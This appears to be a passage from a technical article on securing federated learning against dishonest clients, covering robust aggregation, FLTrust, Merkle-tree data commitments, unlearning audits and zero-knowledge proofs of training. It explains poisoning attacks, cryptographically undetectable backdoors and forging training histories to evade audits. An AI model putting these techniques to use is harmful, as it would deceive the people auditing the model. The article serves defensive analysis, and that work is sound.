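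Both assumptions matter in the hospital example. The honest hospitals A, B, C and E average 1.75, with a spread of 1.69. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the median's coefficient as $\kappa = 4\left(1+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\right)^2$, where $\delta$ is the attackers' share. One attacker in five gives $\kappa \approx 7.1$, which guarantees only that the median lies within about 3.5 of 1.75, although it actually misses by 0.75. A builder with a handful of very different clients should therefore do this calculation before relying on a method described as "provably robust".

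### The error no filter can remove

A better rule can't close the whole gap. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved a lower bound that applies to every training algorithm. Let $\zeta^2$ be the limit on the average squared difference between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. For any algorithm there are cases in which the final model satisfies

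$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla f(\text{model})\rVert^2 \ge \Omega(\delta\zeta^2),$$

where $f$ is the average loss of the honest clients, and $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". At the best possible model this gradient would be zero. The unavoidable error grows with the attackers' share and with the differences among honest clients, and neither more rounds nor more computing power reduces it.

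A server cannot tell a client with unusual data from an attacker. Suppose D's records really gave 1.0 and E invented its 4.0, so the honest average is 1.0. In the original example, D invented its value and the honest average is 1.75. The server receives the same five numbers either way, so it has to publish the same result, which will be off by at least 0.375 in one of the two cases.

Karimireddy and colleagues also found that training can reach the true optimum despite an attack if the model has enough parameters to fit every honest client's data at once. The honest gradients then all shrink towards zero as training nears its end, so an attacker who keeps sending larger updates stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that this condition holds in most realistic settings. The condition doesn't help against free-riders, though, because near the end of training an honest client would also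 send an update close to zero.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has filled in the price of this kind of protection. Chen and colleagues asked what happens when the server guesses the number of attackers wrongly. If it expects $\hat f$ attackers and there are really $f \le \hat f$, no rule can promise a coefficient smaller than

$$\kappa = \frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f},$$

and they showed that Krum, combined with a step that first averages each update with its neighbours, comes within a constant factor of this. For the hospitals with one attacker, a correct guess gives $\kappa = 1/3$ and an error of about 0.75, which happens to be the median's actual miss. A cautious guess of two attackers gives $\kappa = 1$ and an error of 1.3. Guessing too low is worse, since the error can then be arbitrarily large. If D and E both sent 100 and the server trimmed only one value from each end, the result would be 34.

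Privacy noise makes the floor higher. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, studied federations whose published results must barely depend on whether any one client took part. For a model with $d$ parameters and a privacy budget $\varepsilon$ (smaller is stricter), their lower bound contains the familiar term $\frac{f}{n}G^2$, where $G$ measures client differences much as $\zeta$ does, plus a second term proportional to

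$$\left(1+\frac{f}{n}\right)\frac{d\,G^2}{\varepsilon^2 (n-f)^2}.$$

The second term is divided by the square of the number of honest participants, which favours large federations. The divisor is 16 for four honest hospitals and 81 million for 9,000 honest phones. Many earlier proofs that combine privacy with robustness assume gradients of limited size, an assumption that fails even for simple quadratic losses. The method of Islamov and colleagues converges without that assumption.

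### Tests on unlike data

The bounds describe worst cases, not how filters behave in ordinary training. Karimireddy and colleagues first tested filters without attackers. They spread handwritten digits over 20 clients so that the clients held different digits and some digits were much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8 per cent accuracy, Krum 89.9 and the median 80.4. The models trained with Krum and the median had learned only the most common digits. The median, for example, can leave out even a large minority of clients. If 51 clients hold the value 1 and 50 hold −1, the median is 1, while the average is about 0.01.

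Their "mimic" attack exploits the same weakness. In a federation of 25 clients, five attackers copied one honest client's update. When clients held different kinds of data, averaging still reached 92.7 per cent accuracy, while the median fell to 64.3 per cent and Krum to 37.3. No filter can single out the copies as abnormal, because each is identical to an honest client's update. Requiring each client to prove that it trained on its own registered records would expose the copies, because the attackers' records do not produce that update.

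*PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) treats too much agreement between clients as a sign of collusion. Its rule multiplies a score for closeness to other clients by a score for variety among a client's nearest neighbours, then drops the clients with the lowest results. When set to expect two attackers, it removes D, whose number exactly matches B's, but it also removes honest B for the same reason. This mistake is partly due to the one-number example, since two honest updates with a million parameters would hardly ever match. Even so, no rule can determine from the two updates alone which hospital did the work.

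Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small random groups and applies the filter to the group averages, which differ less than individual updates do. With groups of two, accuracy with the median filter rose from 80.4 to 95.6 per cent in the test without attackers, and from 64.3 to 78.6 per cent under the mimic attack. However, one attacker can spoil a whole group. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that groups of size $s$ can multiply the attackers' share by $s$, and that bucketing is not guaranteed to reduce the differences in every round. With groups of two, a rule that could otherwise withstand attacks from just under half the clients may fail when a quarter are attackers.

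In a more recent comparison, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (*SpectralKrum*, 2025) trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The 100 clients had very different data, some holding only a few classes, and ten were sampled for each round. The table gives average accuracy over all rounds, in per cent, with two attackers. In label flipping, attackers relabel their images and then train normally. In sign flipping, they reverse the sign of their updates. An adaptive attacker shapes its update to resemble the pattern of past honest updates.

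| Rule | No attack | Label flipping | Sign flipping | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median (the point with the least total distance to all updates) | 57.8 | 57.1 | 52.1 | 39.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2 | 55.8 | 49.1 | 45.2 |
| MultiKrum (averages several of Krum's choices) | 51.7 | 50.4 | 50.9 | 51.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 48.0 | 47.7 | 43.6 | 35.7 |
| SpectralKrum (Krum in the main directions of past updates) | 44.5 | 39.0 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
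| Krum | 26.8 | 27.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |

The geometric median performs best of these six until the attacker adapts, and then it loses 18 points. MultiKrum scores six points lower when nobody attacks, but its score barely drops under any of the attacks. To choose between them, the server's operator would have to know what kind of attacker to expect. Tripathi and colleagues did not test plain averaging, so their results do not show how much filtering reduces performance when nobody attacks. They also tested a backdoor attack and concluded that filters that examine only updates cannot fully neutralise a well-made backdoor, because its updates look like honest training on slightly different data.

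Wang and colleagues varied how much the data differed between clients. They trained a model on handwritten digits with 20 clients, six of them attackers, and recorded each rule's lowest accuracy across six kinds of attack. The median's lowest accuracy was 86.8 per cent when half the training data was distributed sorted by digit, 52.8 per cent when 60 per cent was sorted, and 9.2 per cent, no better than guessing, when 70 per cent was sorted. Their own rule, which ignores updates beyond a certain distance, stayed above 92 per cent throughout.

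That is a strong result, but it calls for some caution, because a test covers only the attacks its designers thought of. Karimireddy and colleagues strongly recommended centred clipping for practical use after the attacks in their tests did it almost no harm. Wang and colleagues then proved that centred clipping is equivalent to a rule known as Huber aggregation. When they tested that rule against larger malicious updates, its worst result fell to 9.8 per cent at every level of difference.

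### A clean dataset at the server

The rules so far compare clients only with one another. FLTrust, the method of Cao and colleagues, gives the server a reference of its own. The server collects a small clean "root" dataset, about 100 examples in their experiments, and trains on it each round to get its own update $g_0$. Each client's update $g_i$ then receives the trust score

$$TS_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right),$$

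which is 1 if the update points the same way as the server's and 0 if it points at a right angle or backwards. The server rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and averages them with the scores as weights.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's update is (3, 4), which has length 5. A client that sends (30, 40) scores 1, but the server scales its update down to (3, 4). A client that sends (5, 0) scores 0.6. A client that sends (4, −3) scores 0 and has no influence, whether it is an attacker or a hospital with patients unlike any in the root data.

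FLTrust does not need an honest majority. In a digit-recognition test where 60 per cent of the clients were malicious and used an attack designed against FLTrust, its error rate was 4 per cent, the same as that of plain averaging without an attack. On CIFAR-10, with 20 of 100 clients malicious, its error rate was at most 20 per cent under every attack tested, while the median's reached 82 per cent. The root data alone was not enough to train a good model. In a version of the digit test where the data differed from client to client, a model trained only on the root data had an error rate of 21 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for FLTrust.

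The method depends on trusting the server and its examples. Cao and colleagues assume that attackers do not control the server, and their proof assumes that all clients' data and the root data come from the same distribution. In practice, they found that the root data can differ somewhat from the clients' data, but not too much. Hospital E fails that condition if the root data contains nobody with its rare disease. A free-rider that resends the difference between two earlier global models might well score highly, because that difference probably points in roughly the right direction. FLTrust is therefore a statistical filter with a better reference point, despite its name. It suits a task like digit recognition, where an operator can pay people to label 100 examples. Tripathi and colleagues object that a server coordinating phones often has no labelled data, and that collecting some undermines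 the privacy that federated learning was meant to protect.

### Reputation, contracts and liability

Reputation scores carry a judgement from one round to the next. A server might raise a hospital's weight whenever its update lies near the median and lower it otherwise. After ten rounds like the one in the example, D would have a perfect record and E the worst in the federation. Scoring clients this way compounds the filter's mistake every round. Reputation helps more when it is based on separate evidence, such as past audits. Using reputation also assumes that a client cannot discard a bad record by joining under a new name, and that good behaviour so far predicts good behaviour next time. An attacker can train honestly until its weight is high and then send a poisoned update.

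Contracts can be designed to reward honesty. *VISTA* (Akbari Nodehi, Mohajer and colleagues, 2026) considers networks in which attackers may outnumber honest workers, so median-type rules fail. The coordinator accepts a round only if all the reports lie within a set distance of one another, and it rewards either all the workers or none. An attacker who wants the reward must therefore keep its distortion small. The paper proves that if the distance limit adapts over time, training eventually converges at the usual rate even when most workers are dishonest.

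The proof assumes that the attacker values the payment and weighs it separately in each round. An attacker who doesn't care about money could block every update. The scheme also requires all workers to estimate the same gradient, which the hospitals don't do. To accept the submissions 0.9 and 4.0 together, the coordinator would have to allow a difference of at least 3.1, and D could then have sent any number from 0.9 to 4.0.

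Among a few known institutions, liability is probably the strongest form of trust. Korneev and Ramon even assume that such participants cheat only in ways that others cannot detect. Whether liability deters D depends on the chance of being caught. If skipping the training saves a hospital 20,000 euros and the penalty for fraud is 500,000, cheating loses money on average once the chance of discovery exceeds 4 per cent. But if the only evidence is a submitted 1.0 in a round where others sent 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, that chance is close to zero and the size of the penalty hardly matters.

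Liability may be enough to protect five hospitals against poisoning if they have signed a contract, an auditor is allowed to inspect the training logs, they have little to gain from cheating, and they have time to retrain the model after a breach. It does not prevent poisoning caused by a software bug or by an intruder who controls a hospital's computers, because the penalty deters only the hospitals themselves.

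A defence can also rely on trusting the server. Xiang and colleagues assume a trusted server because, they argue, the aggregating party in healthcare and finance is a legally accountable intermediary. If that party cheats, their privacy guarantee fails, as do FLTrust's scores.

### Inspecting the finished model

A federation can test its final model for poor accuracy, but testing cannot detect some kinds of hidden misbehaviour. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed how a malicious trainer can turn any model into one with a backdoor that nobody can find efficiently by querying it.

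Their construction uses digital signatures. The altered model checks whether certain details of the input form a valid signature under the attacker's key. If they do, it gives the output the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves like the original. The attacker, who holds the secret key, can adjust an input slightly so that it carries a signature. An inspector without the key would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the two models differ, which is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

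An inspector who can read the model's code or weights might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore built a backdoor, for one family of learning methods that train on randomly generated features, that stays hidden even from someone with the architecture, the weights and the training data. The trainer can plant it by controlling only the random numbers, even while running the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data.

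The result concerns one party that does all the training, so it applies more directly to a dishonest server than to a single hospital whose update is one of five. It rules out a general test that certifies a finished model as clean, but it doesn't imply that every backdoor is undetectable or that none can be removed. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) later addressed how to remove backdoors without detecting them. Evidence about the training process can partly make up for the lack of a general test, provided that the specification also fixes where the random numbers come from.

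### Whether verification is stronger

Verification can establish whether a client ran its training correctly, which filters and reputation scores cannot do. A sound proof of training rejects D's 1.0 and accepts E's 4.0, no matter how many clients cheat or how much the honest ones differ.

When the data is poisoned, the median does better than verification instead. Suppose every hospital trains as specified, including D, but B relabelled its scans before registering them, and faithful training on them gives −6.0 instead of 1.0. All five proofs are valid, so the verified average includes B's update and is 0.04, whereas it would have been 1.44 with true labels. The median is 0.9, which is much less wrong. If B had relabelled only a few scans and arrived at 0.8, neither defence would have stopped it.

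A filter can limit the damage from poisoned data that a correctness check accepts, but whether it does depends on how alike the honest clients are. Cao and colleagues tested label flipping on activity data from 30 phone users, six of them malicious. Plain averaging had an error rate of 17 per cent, and both the median and the trimmed mean cut this to 5 per cent. Under the same attack on CIFAR-10, averaging had an error rate of 21 per cent, and both filters raised it, the trimmed mean to 27 per cent and the median to 45 per cent.

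The lower bound on error proved by Karimireddy and colleagues still applies when training is verified, because their theorem covers attackers who behave exactly like clients with different data. Even if every client proved it had trained correctly, this minimum error would remain as long as attackers could choose which records to register.

A builder can combine defences by including a filter among the specification's conditions for admission and having clients prove that their hidden updates pass it. Such a federation would catch D and limit the harm from B's −6.0, though it might still reject E. The table sets out the possible cases. "Faithful" means that the client carried out the specified training, and "poisoned" means that it altered its records before registering them. The filter column includes FLTrust, and the last column assumes a sound proof of training on the registered records.

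| Conduct | Update | Data | Example | Statistical filter | Reputation and liability | Proof of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Typical | Clean | A sends 0.9 | Usually keeps it | No reason to act | Accepts |
| Faithful | Atypical | Clean | E sends 4.0 | Removes or shrinks it | A score based on similarity falls, with no wrongdoing to punish | Accepts |
| Faithful | Typical | Poisoned | B relabels a few scans and gets 0.8 | Usually keeps it | Deters only if somebody may check the labels | Accepts |
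| Faithful | Atypical | Poisoned | B relabels many scans and gets −6.0 | Removes or shrinks it | The score falls, and an audit of the labels could establish fault | Accepts |
| Deviating | Typical | Clean | D invents 1.0 | Keeps it | Deters only if D's training records are open to audit | Rejects |
| Deviating | Atypical | Clean | D invents 493 | Removes or shrinks it | The score falls, and the number invites questions | Rejects |
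| Deviating | Typical | Poisoned | B gets −6.0 and sends 0.8 to avoid notice | Usually keeps it | Deters only if somebody may check the labels or the training | Rejects |
| Deviating | Atypical | Poisoned | B gets −6.0 and sends −60 for more effect | Removes or shrinks it | The score falls, and an audit could establish fault | Rejects |

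## Checking which data was used

A proof of training can reject hospital D's invented 1.0 only if it refers to records that D registered earlier. Some published systems leave out this link. As Rizzini and colleagues describe Federify, the public part of its training proof contains the encrypted update and the encryption key, while the dataset appears only among the hidden values. The proof therefore shows that some dataset yields the update, but not that the dataset is the client's own.

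Each client commits to its records before training starts and links every later proof to that commitment. It can then prove much about how it used each record, and these proofs take little computation compared with proving the training itself.

### From records to a Merkle root

The federation first agrees on how to encode each record, for instance as a patient number, the measurements in a fixed order with fixed rounding, the diagnosis, and tags for consent and source. The encoding has to be exact, because writing an age as "61.0" instead of "61" changes the record's hash. Each client then hashes every encoded record together with a fresh random value, builds a Merkle tree over the hashes and publishes the root. The federation stores the root in the setup entry of the transcript, along with the rules for consent, sampling and preprocessing.

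During training, the client proves a joint statement about every step. Let $R$ be the root, $S$ the batch of $b$ records used in the step, $z_j$ a record, $r_j$ its random value and $H$ the hash function. The model before the step is $w$, the model after it is $w'$, the step size is $\eta$, and $\ell$ is the loss, which measures the model's error. The statement is

$$\begin{aligned}
&c_j = H(z_j, r_j)\ \text{is a leaf under } R &&\text{for every } j\in S,\\
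&\mathrm{id}(z_j)\notin \text{Revoked} &&\text{for every } j\in S,\\
&w' = w-\eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{j\in S}\nabla \ell(w; z_j).
\end{aligned}$$

The first two lines are about the data, and the third is about the training. All three must refer to the same $z_j$, because a client that proved them separately could register one set of records and train on another. With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier sees the root, the list of revoked patients and commitments to the two models, but no records. The specification must also define how the client draws $S$ at random.

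### A tree with four patients

Suppose hospital A has four patients, each with a single measured value $x$. The model has one parameter $w$ and the loss is $\tfrac12(w-x)^2$, so the gradient is $w-x$. If $w$ starts at 0 and the step size is 1, one training step moves $w$ to the average of the batch.

| Patient | Value | Leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.7 | 11 |
| 27 | 0.8 | 24 |
| 35 | 1.3 | 36 |
| 48 | 1.2 | 58 |

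To keep the numbers short, let the hash of two neighbours $a$ and $b$ be $3a+5b$ modulo 100. This toy hash is useless for security because anyone can find two inputs with the same result. The left pair gives 3·11 + 5·24 = 153, so its hash is 53. The right pair gives 398, so its hash is 98. Combining the two hashes gives 3·53 + 5·98 = 649, so A publishes 49 as the root.

Patient 35 then withdraws consent, and the federation adds 35 to its revocation list. In the next round, A trains on the other three patients, whose average is 0.9.

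To prove that it used patient 27's record, A starts from leaf 24 and supplies the neighbouring leaf 11 and the right-hand hash 98. Hashing 11 with 24 gives 53, and hashing 53 with 98 gives 49, which matches the root. If A had altered the value after registration, changing the leaf to 25, the result would have been 64. The match shows only that A registered the record, so A must also prove that the value behind leaf 24 is one of the three numbers averaged to produce the update.

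To prove that it did not use patient 35's record, A proves that the batch consists of three different leaves under the root 49, that none of them carries the number 35, and that their values average 0.9. The leaves have to be different because A could otherwise count patient 48 three times and submit 1.2.

Proving that a client did not use a record takes more work than proving that it did. If a client has 600 records and trains for 240 steps on 50 records each, it uses records 12,000 times. The client can prove that a patient's record entered the training by showing one use of it, but to prove that the record never did, it has to show that none of the 12,000 uses involved that record.

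An exclusion proof also covers only the rounds it refers to. If patient 35 withdraws after round 3, the model that A receives in round 4 already reflects that patient's record. Removing this influence is called machine unlearning. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes exact unlearning, which retrains the model without the record, from approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing parameters. In this federation, exact unlearning would require all five hospitals to repeat training from round 1.

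A client can also prove that it never registered a particular patient. The leaves in A's tree are in order of patient number, and those for 27 and 35 are adjacent, so the tree contains no patient 30. This works only if A has also proved that the whole list is in order.

### What a client can prove about each use

Korneev and Ramon point out that statistical filters cannot verify individual uses of the input data. Commitments make such checks possible, but each check leaves the client some freedom.

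| Check | What the client proves | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every record in the batch lies under the root | Use a few convenient records over and over |
| Exclusion | No record in the batch carries a revoked number | Register the same patient again under another number |
| Unchanged data | Every round refers to the same root | Register bad data at the start |
| Sampling quota | Each record enters once per pass, or no group exceeds a set share | Decide which records to register |
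| Licence or source | Each record carries a permitted tag or a valid signature | Write a false tag, if nobody else signs it |

To prove that a record was excluded from training, the federation has to decide what counts as the same record. If the proof compares whole records, a hospital can get past it by changing a patient's age by one year. If it compares patient numbers, the hospital can give the patient a second number. Thudi and colleagues raise a related puzzle about a Lego castle built from friends' bricks. If one friend wants a brick back and another has lent an identical brick that is still unused, the builder can return the unused brick and leave the castle alone. A hospital is in the same position when two patients have identical records and it trained on only one of them.

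A fixed root is simple to check but awkward for a hospital that admits patients every day. The specification can allow a new root at set times, provided the client proves that the new tree contains all the old leaves except the revoked ones. Without this proof, a client could replace its whole dataset between rounds and still pass every membership check.

Rizzini and colleagues describe a system by Akgul and colleagues that combines most of these checks while fine-tuning a language model. Its Merkle tree covers data fingerprints that carry licence and preprocessing tags, and the training proof also enforces the sampling quotas. Each step adds the fingerprint of the data list and the round's identifier to a chain of hashes. Rizzini and colleagues report that these checks add almost nothing to the asymptotic complexity of the training proof, although that describes how the computation grows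 with size, not how long it takes.

### Records, mini-batches and full batches

A client can commit to each record, each mini-batch or the entire dataset at once, and this choice affects what it can easily prove later. Rizzini and colleagues match each of these units to a different way of training.

If every step uses the whole dataset, a single commitment is enough, and proving that a record is absent from it shows that the record was not used in that round. But if the commitment is an ordinary hash of 600 records, proving a statement about one patient requires the client to hash all 600 inside the proof, whereas a path through a Merkle tree takes 10 hashes. After a patient withdraws, the client must also make a new commitment to the remaining data.

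Committing to each record suits training that draws individual examples. It is the most flexible choice because the client can refer to any record separately, which quotas, tags and exclusions require. However, every use of a record requires a Merkle path. In the example with 600 records, 12,000 uses at 10 hashes each come to 120,000 hashes.

With mini-batches, the client opens only one commitment per step, or 240 in all. If the batches stay the same in every pass, it needs only 12 commitments, but training usually works better when the client reshuffles the records between passes. Mini-batch commitments alone also don't stop a client from adding an unregistered record or putting a chosen record in every batch. A federation that wants both flexibility and control can have clients register a tree of individual records, commit to each batch as they use it, and prove that the batch came from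 the tree.

### VPFL: registered data without proof of use

*VPFL* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few federated systems that check data. According to Rizzini and colleagues, data owners give their raw data to a client, which commits to it in a Merkle tree. An owner can then ask for a proof that its data is in the tree, with a signature confirming that the client committed to it before training began.

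In each round, each client sends the server its update with a zero-knowledge proof that the values lie below a limit. It also posts a commitment to the update on a public bulletin board. The server adds up the accepted updates, and an auditor can combine the posted commitments to check whether the result matches the commitment to the total.

VPFL needs little computation. In a test with 100 clients and a small digit-recognition model, the proof about the data took 26 milliseconds to produce and 39 to check, after a one-time setup of 130 milliseconds. The proof about the size of an update took 92 milliseconds to produce and 41 to check, and the evidence about the aggregation took 1.3 seconds to produce and 0.7 to check.

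These figures are low because VPFL does not prove the training. One proof covers the committed records and another covers the submitted update, but no equation connects the two. Hospital D could register its real records, give every patient a valid proof of inclusion, and then submit any invented number below the limit. Rizzini and colleagues conclude that VPFL makes data storage auditable but does not prove that the client used the data.

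Adding the missing connection takes far longer than committing to the data. For VerifiableFL, the hardware-based system, Rizzini and colleagues list 0.62 seconds per round for the data claim and 866 seconds for the training claim, with the language model GPT-2. A builder who proves the training anyway therefore has little reason to leave out the data commitment.

Data checks can also have design errors. In *Vulnerabilities of NSPFL*, Wu, Luo and colleagues found significant flaws in both the privacy protection and the data check of NSPFL, a federated learning scheme designed to audit data integrity.

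### PoCoFL: checking a policy on committed data

*PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) proposes an approach between proving that data exists and proving the whole training run. The federation agrees on policies, which are conditions that each contribution must meet, and clients prove in zero knowledge that their contributions meet them.

In the basic version, the client commits to its dataset and its update, then proves that the resulting model has a loss below an agreed threshold on the committed data. The proof also fixes the client's weight in the average to the number of records in the committed dataset. This prevents a hospital with 1,000 records from simply claiming 10,000, although it could still pad the dataset with made-up records.

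The policy does not cover the local training. Suppose all of D's patients have the value 0.2. With the loss from the earlier example, honest training gives a loss of 0, and D's invented 1.0 gives ½·0.8² = 0.32. A threshold of 0.1 rejects D, but a threshold of 0.5 accepts it. Hospital E passes at either threshold if its update fits its own patients, so the policy is fairer to unusual hospitals than a filter is. D can also pass the stricter threshold by committing to fabricated patients who all have the value 1.0.

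In the basic procedure, clients make new commitments each round, so D could even fabricate different patients every time. George and colleagues suggest that clients register their dataset commitments when they join, so that later proofs refer to the same data. They also state that the proof does not show that the data is genuine or representative, and leave that question to data governance. The EU AI Act sets data governance requirements for high-risk systems from December 2027 (August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices).

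To test whether the policy helps, George and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 100 clients for 100 rounds. In two of the rounds, 20 per cent of the clients submitted a model that always predicted "0". The final accuracy was 49.4 per cent with the policy and 33.1 per cent without it. But the attack was crude, since a model that always predicts the same digit has a high loss on almost any dataset. A model with a backdoor that leaves ordinary predictions intact could have a loss below the threshold.

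George and colleagues timed the proofs in a separate test. A client took about 80 seconds per round to produce one on a 32-thread cloud machine, and the verifier took 0.9 seconds to check it. Each proof covered only four small images, so covering a hospital's whole dataset would presumably take much longer. Proofs for a policy that also limits how much a model forgets about earlier tasks took 542 seconds each.

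### What a commitment cannot show

All these checks start from the records the client chose to register, so scans that hospital B relabelled before registering them still pass. If nobody else saw the original diagnoses, no calculation on the records can recover them.

A root also doesn't show what a client left out. Hospital C might have 10,000 eligible records and register only the 6,000 that suit it. The other hospitals could notice this only by comparing the number of registered records with an outside source, such as a disease register, and would then depend on that source being complete.

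The federation also cannot find out whether C used the same records elsewhere. C could train a commercial model on them or sell a copy, and its proofs to the federation would still be valid. When a patient withdraws consent, an exclusion proof covers the federation's training but not other copies of the record.

A client can also do harm with true records. Hospital A could register only patient 48 and train exactly as specified, and its update would be 1.2 instead of 0.9. Thudi and colleagues cite work by Shumailov and colleagues showing that an attacker who controls only the order of the training examples can slow learning, stop it, or teach the model behaviour that is not in the data. A fixed rule for drawing batches prevents a client from choosing the order, but the client can still choose which records to register. A filter may limit the damage from that choice.

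Multi-party computation has the same limitation, which is built into its definition of security. Cryptographers compare a protocol with an ideal world in which every party hands its input to an incorruptible referee, who computes the result. A protocol is secure against malicious parties if they can achieve nothing in it that they couldn't achieve in the ideal world. But even in the ideal world, each party can give the referee any input it likes. Hospital E, whose real value is 40 tenths, could instead submit 50, split among the three machines as 73, 92 and 85. The machines would correctly compute a total of 90 tenths and an average of 1.8, and no security guarantee would have failed.

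The machines can require that E's input match an earlier commitment. E then has to choose its input before it sees how training develops, so it can't adapt false data to the current model, though it can still choose false data at the start.

### Signatures at the source

A third party can vouch for the data. A laboratory could sign each test result when it produces it, and a hospital could then prove in zero knowledge that every record under its root carries a valid signature from an approved laboratory. If hospital B changed a signed result, the signature would no longer match.

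This moves the trust from the hospital to the laboratory and to whoever approves laboratories. The signature shows only that someone with the laboratory's key issued the record. It would still be valid if the sample had been mixed up or the key had been stolen. It also protects only what the laboratory signed. A scanner can sign an image, but the diagnosis usually comes later from a doctor, so B could attach a false label to a genuine scan unless the doctor signs the label and the image together.

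Signatures don't prevent selection either. C can leave out 4,000 signed records as easily as unsigned ones. Two hospitals that treated the same patient can also both register the same signed record, which then counts twice unless the federation checks for duplicates across hospitals.

*Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, 2026), a system for proving federated training, uses a trusted auditor to check that the inputs are authentic. For five hospitals that already undergo inspections, this may be more practical than equipping every scanner with a signing key. The guarantee then depends on how carefully the auditor compares the registered data with the original files, which an auditor can usually do only for a sample.

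### Why the finished weights do not settle the matter

An auditor cannot reliably tell which data was used by examining only the finished model, because Thudi and colleagues showed that two datasets with no records in common can lead to the same weights. This is possible because each training step uses only the average gradient of a batch. In the four-patient example, patients 12 and 35 have the values 0.7 and 1.3, while patients 27 and 48 have 0.8 and 1.2, so both pairs average 1.0. Hospital A could train on patient 35's record after the patient withdrew consent, then log that it had used patients 27 and 48.

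Thudi and colleagues call this forging. To forge a step, they draw many random batches from the permitted records and keep the one whose effect is closest to that of the real batch. In experiments, they found suitable replacements for standard models and datasets, within a small per-step tolerance for rounding differences between computers. A verifier who repeats every step in the log would therefore accept the forged history. They conclude that nobody can prove from a training history alone that certain data played no part in it. In their view, the only claim about unlearning that an auditor can check is that the trainer ran a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny.

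Later work disputes how practical the attack is. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that current methods do not produce gradients similar enough to escape detection. In theory, infinitely many batches may give exactly the same gradient if the records can contain any real numbers, but finding one made of permissible records, such as images with valid pixel values, is much harder. Forging is also harder for a real model than in the four-patient example, because the forger has to match a gradient of millions of numbers instead of one.

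This matters more to a federation whose checks are loose. Forgery is easier when the verifier allows large rounding errors and lets clients choose their own batches. Registering the data beforehand is not enough to prevent it, because the replacement records may all be registered too. If the specification draws the batches at random and the proof uses exact arithmetic, A cannot choose replacement records. Suppose the draw picks patients 27 and 48 and A proves that its update is 1.0. A may also have run the training privately with patient 35's record, but that run did not affect the update.

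### Membership inference as evidence of use

Membership inference is a statistical test that uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a record was in its training data. A model often has a lower loss on examples in its training data than on similar examples outside that data. Thudi and colleagues report that earlier work used such tests to check whether approximate unlearning had succeeded.

Forging shows why the test cannot give a definite answer. If training with and without a patient's record leads to the same weights, any test that examines only the weights gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one of them. In a federation, the tested model also combines the work of all five hospitals, so even a correct result doesn't identify the hospital that used the record.

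When an auditor tests many patients, false alarms can outnumber real detections. Suppose 1,000 patients have withdrawn consent, a hospital secretly used five of their records, and the test detects half of the records used while raising a false alarm for 1 per cent of the others. The auditor can expect about ten false alarms and two or three real detections, with no way to tell them apart. The false-alarm rate is also hard to measure. Ideally the auditor would train many comparable models without the record in question, but the federation has produced only one model. Comparing the record with newer ones can mislead, because newer scans may come from a different machine, which can raise the model's loss.

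Planting a decoy gives stronger evidence. A data owner could generate 1,000 equally plausible artificial records, pick one at random and give only that one to hospital D. If the finished model hadn't trained on the decoy, the probability of it fitting the decoy better than all the other 999 records would be only 1 in 1,000, so such a result is strong evidence that D used it. The specification would have to allow artificial records. The test also can't show that D left the decoy out, because a model may train on a record without memorising it.

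## Proving local training with zero-knowledge proofs

A decoy can show that hospital D used a particular record, but not that D's update came from the specified training. To show that, D can rewrite the training program as a list of equations and prove in zero knowledge that it knows hidden values that satisfy all of them. An invented update fails this check however ordinary it looks, and the method needs no special hardware. But it takes so much computation that federated systems have so far only proved the training of small models.

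### One gradient step as equations

Suppose D trains a model that predicts an outcome $y$ as $wx$ from one measurement $x$, with the loss $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$. The model arrives with $w=0.5$, the step size is $\eta=0.5$, and D's record has $x=2$ and $y=1.2$. One gradient step consists of four small calculations:

$$p = wx = 1.0,\qquad e = p-y = -0.2,\qquad g = ex = -0.4,\qquad w' = w-\eta g = 0.7.$$

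The update is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, which is what honest training gives D in the running example.

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime, so D first multiplies every input by 10. This gives $W=5$, $X=20$, $Y=12$ and a step size of $H=5$. Multiplying two scaled numbers also multiplies their scales, and the equations have to correct for this:

$$\begin{aligned}
P &= W X && 100 = 5\cdot 20\\
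E &= P - 10\,Y && -20 = 100-120\\
G &= E X && -400 = -20\cdot 20\\
1000\,W' + R &= 1000\,W - H G && 7000 + 0 = 5000+2000
\end{aligned}$$

So $W'=7$, which stands for 0.7. The remainder $R$ holds what D loses by rounding, and another condition keeps $R$ between 0 and 999. Negative numbers wrap around, so −20 becomes the prime minus 20.

If D claims its invented update of 1.0, $W'$ must be 15, and the left side of the last equation would be at least 15,000, while the right side would be 7,000. D could make the equations balance by changing the hidden outcome from 1.2 to 2.0, which gives an update of exactly 1.0. The proof must therefore also check the record against the dataset commitment.

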